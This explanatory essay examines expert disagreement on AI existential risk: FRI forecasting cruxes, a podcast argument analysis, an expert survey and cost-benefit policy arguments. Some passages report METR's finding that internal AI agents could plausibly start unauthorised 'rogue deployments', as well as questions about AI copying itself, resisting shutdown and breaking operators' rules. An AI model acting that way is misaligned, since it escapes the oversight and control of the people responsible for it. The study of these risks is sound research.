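At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, these were 0.12 and 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six mentioned an insight that seems to have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

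Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side adopting the other's view. Among the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and about 41 percent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars also had new studies to discuss that they had designed with their opponents, while FRI's participants had only arguments and the news.

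Rosenberg and colleagues then considered four explanations for the gap: the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the long run, or their views of the world differed on much more than AI.

They found moderate evidence against the first. In a survey after the project, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists matched closely. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and the sceptics knew that the concerned participants expected AI systems with many different goals to seek resources and resist being switched off. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group, as were six of the eleven concerned participants. Listing the other side's arguments doesn't prove deep understanding, and some participants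 still thought their opponents had misunderstood them. But Alexander's explanation looks much weaker after 80 hours of reading and discussion than it did after the tournament.

### How to score a crux

To test the second explanation, FRI needed a way to compare cruxes. An alarming event is a poor crux if hardly anyone expects it to happen. FRI therefore asked each participant how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened, then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it did not.

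The report's example is a forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28 percent, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7 percent. These numbers are consistent because their weighted average is the forecast she started with:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

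Her forecast will therefore move by 8 points or by 4.3 points, an average of about 5.6. A question's "value of information" is this kind of average, but FRI calculates it on a logarithmic scale because it considers a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often more significant than one from 15 to 18 percent. Alice's question would have ranked among the best for the concerned group, but it would give her only about 2 percent of the information she would get from knowing whether the catastrophe happens.

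A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best-performing question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that the most advanced AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, assesses whether new AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and named the median pair Blake and Yael.

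| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Evaluators find the three abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. If the evaluators find the abilities, the gap will grow to about 30.3 points, and if they don't, it will shrink to 19.2. FRI combined the pair's two estimates of how likely the finding is into a single figure of 22.2 percent. The expected gap is then

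0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

which is about one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35 percent, which the report converts into 1.22 points. Either way, the best question that 22 people could find in two months would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

The question brings Blake and Yael closer mainly because Yael will worry less if evaluators don't find the abilities. If they do, Yael will become much more worried, while Blake's worry will hardly change. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent, but that person saw only a 1 percent chance of such a finding.

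Sceptics expect to learn so little partly because they are already confident that a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent cannot also think it more than 10 percent likely that new evidence will push that figure above 1 percent, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then exceed their present one. A low score therefore does not mean that the sceptics are closed-minded.

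For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25 to 6 percent if three of five named alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) halved their own estimates, but the same change would not move the median sceptic's forecast. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5 percent chance of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants probably treated such a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning simply to follow their friends. Even so, if each side waits for its own experts to change their minds, a report by the other side's experts is unlikely to persuade it.

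Several popular topics scored zero for the median member of either group. These included faster economic growth in the United States, a partisan split over AI, and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. Participants disagreed about what world economic growth above 15 percent in a single year before 2070 would imply about the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no net effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that such AI existed.

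These scores are rough. FRI asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the scenario raised the concerned group's median forecast to 37 percent. When the group spent about an hour on the question, the scenario lowered the forecast to 17 percent. The concerned group also expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several members later changed their forecasts because of policy. There may also be a better crux that nobody thought of.

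### Similar forecasts for the next thousand years

The third explanation, different long-term expectations, had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent and the median concerned participant at 88 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Three sceptics answered "never".

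The sceptics expected the delay because they thought a long tail of tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20.4 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned gave this a 4 percent chance.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. The medians were as follows.

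| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The columns do not add up exactly because the median in each row can belong to a different person.)

The two groups differ more than a hundredfold on existential catastrophe by 2100, but their totals in the bottom row are almost the same. The concerned expect the danger soon, and the sceptics spread it over centuries. The similar totals are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The wider set mixes extinction with outcomes that people could recover from, so two people can reach similar totals while fearing different things. For example, the sceptics gave a 4 percent chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, compared with 2 percent from the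 concerned. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts for the year 3000 either, and most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years.

What a government should do now also depends on when the danger will come. Someone who expects it after 2200 can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more about the technology.

### How fast the world changes and how far to trust an argument

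Rosenberg and colleagues thought these forecasts reflected differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, that new technologies take longer to spread than their inventors expect, and that people respond to dangers as they appear. The concerned group began by observing that when a more intelligent species arrives, as humans did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

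The concerned were also more willing to rely on a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Blake said that when theory hits reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory has a solid basis in something like mathematics.

Both groups reasoned that a long list of conditions is unlikely to be met in full, but they listed different conditions. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned list the things that must go right for it to survive. As an invented example, if extinction requires five steps, each with a 25 percent chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1 percent. If survival requires five successes, each with a 95 percent chance given the ones before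 it, the chance of survival is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, which leaves a risk of about 23 percent. These results are close to the two groups' opening medians. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the dispute is about which list describes the world, and more facts about present-day AI models may do little to settle it.

This is still an epistemic disagreement, though the study did not set out to test whether the groups also differed morally. *Why they disagree*, a text analysis of public debates about AI, also traces disputes over existential risk to assumptions about how complex systems behave.

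Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why some people trust theory more than others do, but suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may influence this. The sceptics were more likely to answer emails promptly and meet deadlines, which might mean they were more conscientious. However, people who had enjoyed one forecasting tournament enough to join a second project would probably be conscientious anyway.

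### What has happened since 2023

The leading crux has until the end of 2030 to resolve and appears to be still open as of December 2026. The closest finding is in METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But the agents could not have made one highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

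This is closer to a yes than most of the 2023 sceptics expected, but it falls short. METR assessed agents inside companies, while the question is about evading deactivation in the wild, and a small deployment that a determined company could shut down does not show that agents can evade being switched off. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke their operators' rules do not settle the question either, because a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

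Even a clear positive result might not produce agreement. One sceptic, James, argued in 2023 that models might have the three abilities in only a very weak form, and that finding them would lead people to work harder on safeguards. Some in the concerned group said they would be reassured, because a successful evaluation would mean somebody was checking properly. METR's access also depended on the companies' consent. The companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of their information, and they could redact non-public details, so a sceptic who wants an independent demonstration could ask for more.

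Better evidence on who forecasts AI well comes from the 2022 tournament, although it covers the 169 participants and not these 22 in particular. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome the experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters a 2.3 percent chance. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

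This counts against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for what AI can do on tests, but it doesn't show that the concerned are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group did better than simply predicting no change, so assuming that things stay the same is often a good habit. FRI also found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of long-term risks. Policymakers therefore can't yet use track records to decide which side to believe, and probably won't be able to until many more questions resolve in 2030.

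### When the gap matters for policy

If the disagreement will last for years, it matters whether governments can act before it is settled. Ezra Karger, who worked on both FRI studies, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that recent AI policy debates assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that people rarely state the probability they start from. Some measures don't require them to agree on that probability.

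The following example is an illustration, and its costs and benefits are invented. As in the calculation about heeding a warning, *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *L* the loss, but here the measure removes only a share *r* of the risk, and society pays its cost *C* whether or not the danger is real. The measure is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*rL*).

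The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose that the loss is worth $1,000 trillion and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, so that *rL* is $100 trillion. If the measure is a programme of independent safety tests that costs $50 billion, it breaks even at 0.05 percent. The programme is worth $120 billion at the median sceptic's final forecast of 0.12 percent and $20 trillion at the median concerned forecast of 20 percent, so both should support it. A long halt to AI development that removed the same share of the risk but cost $5 trillion would break even at 5 percent, so the concerned participant should support it and the sceptic should oppose it.

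One sceptic came close to this reasoning, writing that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policy response because both were "too damn high". That is true of any measure already justified at 1 percent, but not of the halt in the example, which is justified at 25 percent and not at 1 percent. Still, the remark shows that people who forecast a low risk may take it seriously. Another sceptic called 1 percent "a high risk", and the sceptics were much more likely than the concerned to count precaution against unlikely disasters among the best arguments for worrying about AI.

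Some of the opposition is stronger than the medians suggest. The sceptics' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 2 percent, and by the lowest forecast the testing programme would be worth only $100 million.

The illustration also assumes that everyone agrees about *r* and *L*, which may not be true. If countries enforced a pause in AI research of at least six months, the median concerned forecast would fall from 25 to 9 percent, while the median sceptic's would fall only from 0.10 to 0.09 percent. Most participants seem to have considered what kind of world would agree to a pause, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the pause itself. But they suggest that the sceptics expected a pause to remove a smaller share of the risk, which would widen the split. A sceptic who counts future generations in *L* could support a more expensive measure than a concerned participant who does not.

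CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, unlike the randomness of an ordinary die. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and quoting a single number would hide how little anyone knows about the die. A government could likewise treat the FRI forecasts as a range, from 0.12 to 20 percent. The testing programme would pass anywhere in that range, but the halt would pass in only part of it, so the government would need another way to decide on the halt.

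Like an incompletely theorized agreement, the break-even rule doesn't settle what to do first, and the size of the gap between the groups matters a great deal for that decision. If the groups agree on everything else, the concerned participant values each dollar spent on preventing a catastrophe about 167 times as highly as the sceptic does. Both could vote for the $50 billion testing programme, but the sceptic might want to spend the money on something else first, such as reducing the harm that AI is already doing.

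## Which premises experts dispute when they discuss AI risk

The participants in FRI's eight-week debate differed mainly in their assumptions about how the world works. *Why they disagree*, a paper by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of arguments. The paper, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in September 2026, used language models to break down what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* had said about AI. When guests disagreed about existential risk, they disagreed more often about what causes what than about values, which seldom conflicted.

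This matters for cooperation because people expect moral disagreements to be harder to settle than factual ones. Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023), in *Decoding cultural conflicts*, asked 475 Americans about fictional managers who were considering proposals such as a workplace daycare centre. Participants thought agreement was less likely when the managers disagreed about whether the company had a moral duty to help parents than when they disagreed about whether the centre would help parents. The evidence is modest, since two earlier experiments in the same series found no clear difference.

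### From a podcast to chains of premises

The podcast suits this kind of analysis because its interviews typically last two to three hours and Fridman raises similar themes with many guests. The researchers used the first 493 episodes, apart from two that were unavailable. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined their summaries. The same three models then divided each summary into conclusions and the premises that supported them. A typical argument had five premises, and the models gave each premise one of five labels:

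- Definitional premises state what a term covers. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that claims nobody can test are religious speculation and not science.
- Factual premises state what is or was the case. Yudkowsky said that developers train AI systems on computers connected to the internet.
- Forecasts state what will happen. The investor Kai-Fu Lee expected AI to displace few workers for five years and many more after that.
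- Causal premises state what leads to what. Ray Dalio, who founded a hedge fund, said that automation widens gaps in wealth.
- Evaluative premises state what is good or bad. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it desirable to move people from worse jobs to better ones.

Next, the models paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on each of three topics the researchers had chosen: existential risk, jobs, and human relationships, including relationships with AI companions. Two conclusions counted as disagreeing only if one person could not hold both. For each disagreement, the models looked for the premises that conflicted and worked out which conflicts were "roots", meaning that they depended on no other conflict. To find the roots, the models checked whether settling one conflict would make any of the others disappear.

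### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun told Fridman that the catastrophic risks of AI were overstated and manageable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly end in catastrophe, said guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence was as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments and classified three as root conflicts.

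One source of disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy is how they expect AI to develop. LeCun expects it to improve gradually, beginning with systems about as smart as a cat, so engineers can add guardrails along the way. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, rewrite their own code and come into contact with malicious people. According to the models, four other disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed about this: whether guardrails added step by step can ever be enough, whether anyone can reliably make an AI system obey, whether better AI is automatically safer, and whether AI is more like a jet engine, which engineers made safe over decades, or a perpetual motion machine.

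The causal root of the disagreement is whether well-behaved AI systems could stop the ones that go rogue. The factual root is whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technological dangers is evidence about a disaster that allows no second chance. Koçak, Puranam and Truong conclude that a broad argument has been narrowed to three specific questions that people can research.

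Reducing the dispute to these roots is useful but too neat. The two forecasts do not contradict each other, since AI could arrive gradually and still rewrite its own code. Agreeing that progress will be gradual would not answer Yampolskiy's main objection either. He argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, which is no easier if the software arrives slowly. The other two roots may be the same, because in both of them LeCun's claim conflicts with Yampolskiy's premise that an existential disaster allows no second chance.

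The researchers also remark that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. This is surely right, but neither extracted argument contains an evaluative premise, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a conflict of values, though there may be one. Yampolskiy objects that safety cannot be guaranteed, while LeCun is satisfied if the risk is manageable. Someone who accepted both claims would still have to decide how much risk of extinction is tolerable. If Rudner was right about evidence, that decision is partly moral.

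### Causes and forecasts more often than values

The table gives the share of root disagreements of each type, averaged over all the pairs of arguments on a topic.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |

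A type of premise could produce few roots simply because speakers seldom used it, so the researchers compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all premises. Evaluative premises made up 16.6 percent of the premises about existential risk but only 11.1 percent of the roots. Causal premises made up 28.7 percent of the premises and 40.1 percent of the roots. On both existential risk and jobs, the guests clashed over values less often than they would have if their conflicts had been spread evenly across all premises.

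On relationships, values accounted for 25.7 percent of the premises and 29.6 percent of the roots. The difference is not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +17 percentage points, so the data are compatible with values mattering either less or much more than expected. The sample was small, with 34 optimistic conclusions and 25 pessimistic ones. Even for existential risk, the models formed the 7,477 pairs from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions.

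Two pairs of experts show what a conflict of values looks like. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, said that 80 percent of conversations with its chatbot made users feel better immediately. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute any such measurement, but he thought contact with real people was preferable, and better measurements of users' moods would not change that. Altman and Dalio agreed that automation would eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains would spread and whether new jobs would appear without government help. They also disagreed about whether a change that is good on average calls for emergency measures if it harms many people.

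### How the five types fit the three kinds

Disagreements over definitional, factual, forecast and causal premises are mostly epistemic, and those over evaluative premises are mostly normative. By this classification, almost 89 percent of the root disagreements about existential risk are epistemic.

However, the fit is imperfect. The models occasionally produced a label outside the five types, and the researchers then chose one by hand. They classed a dispute as evaluative if it was about whether evidence or a probability estimate justifies belief or action. For example, Bostrom and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who favours rapid AI development, disagreed over whether estimates of the risk warrant action. Stix and Maas would call this dispute epistemic. The labels are also sometimes inconsistent. Andreessen and Yudkowsky's dispute over whether anyone can test the warnings about AI is labelled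 factual in one comparison of their arguments and evaluative in another.

None of the five labels is specific to pragmatic disagreement. For example, some guests argued that acting now would achieve little if superintelligence is centuries away. This argument is about tractability, but under the five labels it is coded as a forecast about when the danger will come and a causal claim about what present effort can achieve. When the researchers grouped the arguments about existential risk by the question they addressed, they put this one under whether precaution is premature or overdue, along with claims about which dangers deserve money and attention first. An unknown part of the 40.1 percent may therefore be pragmatic disagreement.

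### Are values really secondary?

The first version of *Why they disagree* concluded that disputes over existential risk and jobs involved no significant disagreement on moral values. The revised figures still support this for the guests' stated arguments on those two topics. They are much weaker evidence about disagreements between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, because few critics from AI ethics appear on the podcast. Of the 3,215 topic labels the models gave to guests' conclusions, only 50 were for bias, fairness and discrimination, compared with 209 for existential risk. The models also assigned labels for other present harms, including 114 for misinformation and 138 for the concentration of power, but the researchers did not analyse the disagreements on those topics.

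A more representative guest list would not have solved the problem, because the models compared only optimists with pessimists on the same topic. An ethics researcher who worries about biased software and a safety researcher who worries about extinction are both pessimists, and on different topics, so the method would never pair their main arguments. The method also excludes differences of emphasis. Ng, for example, argued that talk of aligning artificial general intelligence distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. The models compared this with the economist Paul Krugman's argument that automation poses no new kind of threat, and found no conflicting premises. Krugman was discussing what automation does to jobs, while Ng was discussing which problems deserve attention, which is mostly what the two camps argue about.

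Koçak, Puranam and Truong chose the podcast partly because its guests influence what many other people think, and they do not present the guests as a random sample. The guests' influence is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't make them representative of AI ethics researchers.

Another difficulty is that guests left 42.5 percent of the evaluative premises unsaid, so the models had to infer them. The researchers expected this, since people often think their goals are obviously good and don't mention them. They reconstruct whatever premises an argument needs to be coherent, which lets them count a value the speaker never expressed. This is better than ignoring what people leave out, but it recovers only the minimum. A longtermist and someone who cares only about people alive today can both rely on the premise that extinction would be terrible, so reconstructing it doesn't show how their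 values differ, which a study of moral disagreement would need to find.

People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Koçak and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the beliefs people use to justify an action need not be those that motivated it. *Why they disagree* responds that its analysis covers only expressed reasoning, and assumes that speakers were trying to be coherent but not that they were sincere. This defends the finding by limiting it to what people argue about in public. Their private reasons could depend more on moral values, and there is other evidence that people's moral visions for AI differ.

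The models may also be biased towards causal explanations. According to the first version of the paper, earlier research found that language models could diagnose the source of a conflict almost as well as people, but attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs. People seem to have a similar bias, since participants whom Koçak and colleagues told only that two managers had differing opinions suspected a causal disagreement more than a moral one. If the models simply label too many premises as causal, the comparison with how often each type appears will correct for some of the error, but it won't correct for a tendency to overlook moral conflicts.

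Humans checked only the earlier part of the process. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries that the models had written. For the later search for conflicts, the researchers report how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict in about 74 percent of cases and located it in exactly the same premises in about 60 percent. Two models can agree and both be wrong, so a human check of the root disagreements would be more convincing.

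### A tool or an agent

A survey of AI experts found a similar split over how AI will behave. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people to rate nine statements based on common objections from interviews with AI researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", respondents tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that catastrophic risks were overstated, and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", they tended to think that advanced AIs would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

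The podcast guests disagreed about the same thing. LeCun argued that the desire to dominate is hardwired into social species and that engineers have no significant incentive to build it into machines. Other guests expected almost any very capable system to protect itself. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that experts disagree about a causal question, whether such drives come with intelligence or only with a particular design.

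The clusters are tendencies, though, and many people don't belong clearly to either. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The survey also provides little evidence about values, because hardly any of its statements concern them. The clearest exception is the statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare. About 57 percent agreed with it, and respondents' answers were only weakly related to their other beliefs.

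Field also asked how well respondents knew certain AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who knew less about it were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, showed a similar pattern. Of those who knew that concept at least fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

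From this, Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it. The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People may read about AI safety because they are already worried, rather than becoming worried by reading about it. Much of the correlation may also come from the safety researchers in the sample, who are both worried and well read. Field had respondents read a short passage, either a warning about technology or a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk, and no passage had a statistically significant effect on their opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in FRI's debate hardly changed their minds after 80 hours. The most concerned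 respondents had gaps in their knowledge too, and knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning.

All these results come from a small sample that may be unrepresentative. About 10 percent of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed responded, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. Only 9.3 percent of respondents were safety researchers, about ten people at most, and most of those researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents could describe themselves as academics, industry professionals or safety researchers, but the survey did not offer AI ethics as a choice. Some respondents still raised AI ethics concerns. One, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, said people expect it to come from rogue AI, when it could come from slow harms that accumulate, such as fake news and growing inequality.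 Someone with that view could regard AI as a tool and still expect a catastrophe.

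## Whether different moral views lead to different policies

Neither the podcast study nor Field's survey provides much evidence about how the camps differ morally. But a moral disagreement matters for policy only if people with different values would support different measures, and they may not. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations count for nothing. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to major regulations. Shulman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford, advise longtermists to ask governments only for what such an analysis supports.

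### Four moral views

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends this view by comparing how much $100 can help people soon with how much it can help people more than about a century from now. $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives, since saving one life costs about $4,000. For AI, the paper assumes at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 percent of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, about 100 trillion people are still to come, so the $100 saves an expected 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as bednets would. The paper's main estimate of the number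 of future people is ten billion times larger.

The assumed risk is slightly below the 0.12 percent that the median sceptic gave at the end of FRI's debate, so doubting that AI is very dangerous is not enough reason to reject the argument.

Some philosophers question whether people ought to do whatever would be best. Greaves and MacAskill think they ought to when so much is at stake. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make ordinary duties and permissions insignificant. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with moral views on which many small claims cannot add up to outweigh a large one. On such a view, a child who will otherwise die of malaria may have a stronger claim to help than trillions of people who would each gain a tiny chance of something good.

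Other people may care only about those who already exist. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines a discovery that lets everyone live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Nobody is worse off, so someone who counts only the living has no objection, while a longtermist sees an enormous loss. Greaves and MacAskill concede that preventing extinction may lose much of its value on such "person-affecting" views. They reply that AI could also leave a large population living for a very long time under a hostile system or a dictator, and someone can want to improve those lives without thinking it good to create more people.

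The priority view holds that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off. Derek Parfit introduced it in a lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, using an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent must choose between helping one child and giving a smaller benefit to another child who is worse off. A utilitarian chooses the greater benefit. Someone who favours the worse-off child may want the children to be more equal, or may think that people in bad situations deserve priority. Rendall explains that someone who holds the priority view would consider it just as important to help the worse-off child if nobody else were better off. The priority view doesn't inherently favour people alive today, because future people could be badly off too.

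Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres reject the outlook that produced much of this discussion. They group longtermism, effective altruism and five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace the moral framework behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. Gebru is also concerned about harms that begin before anyone uses a product. TIME describes DAIR's work on the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom the industry depends.

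Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the TESCREAL label is informative. An idea's origins don't show that it is false, and Shulman and Thornley's main argument doesn't need a longtermist premise. But the complaint about who gains power and who does the badly paid work applies to a policy whatever moral theory its supporters hold.

### How Shulman and Thornley get to $646 billion

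Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their risks for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

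They propose a package of measures that includes vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which means it would have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing one.

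To put a price on this, they use the "value of a statistical life", which agencies derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million and a lowest figure of about $7 million. Shulman and Thornley take the lowest:

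- A catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

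The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, the department's main figure and a discount rate of 3 percent), the package is worth about $8 trillion, twenty times its cost.

Longtermism can have had very little influence on this result. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, a life saved a century from now counts for about a thousandth of a life saved today. Greaves and MacAskill's argument, by contrast, would fail if people discounted future welfare even modestly just because it is in the future.

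### A moral dispute becomes an epistemic one

The calculation needs no assumption about how much future people matter, but it relies on Ord's probabilities, which many people reject. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, since human-level AI did not exist when they wrote, but they argue that the figures need not be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

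This answer is convincing for pandemics. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they list is for pandemic measures. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and note that pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Accepting this doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event.

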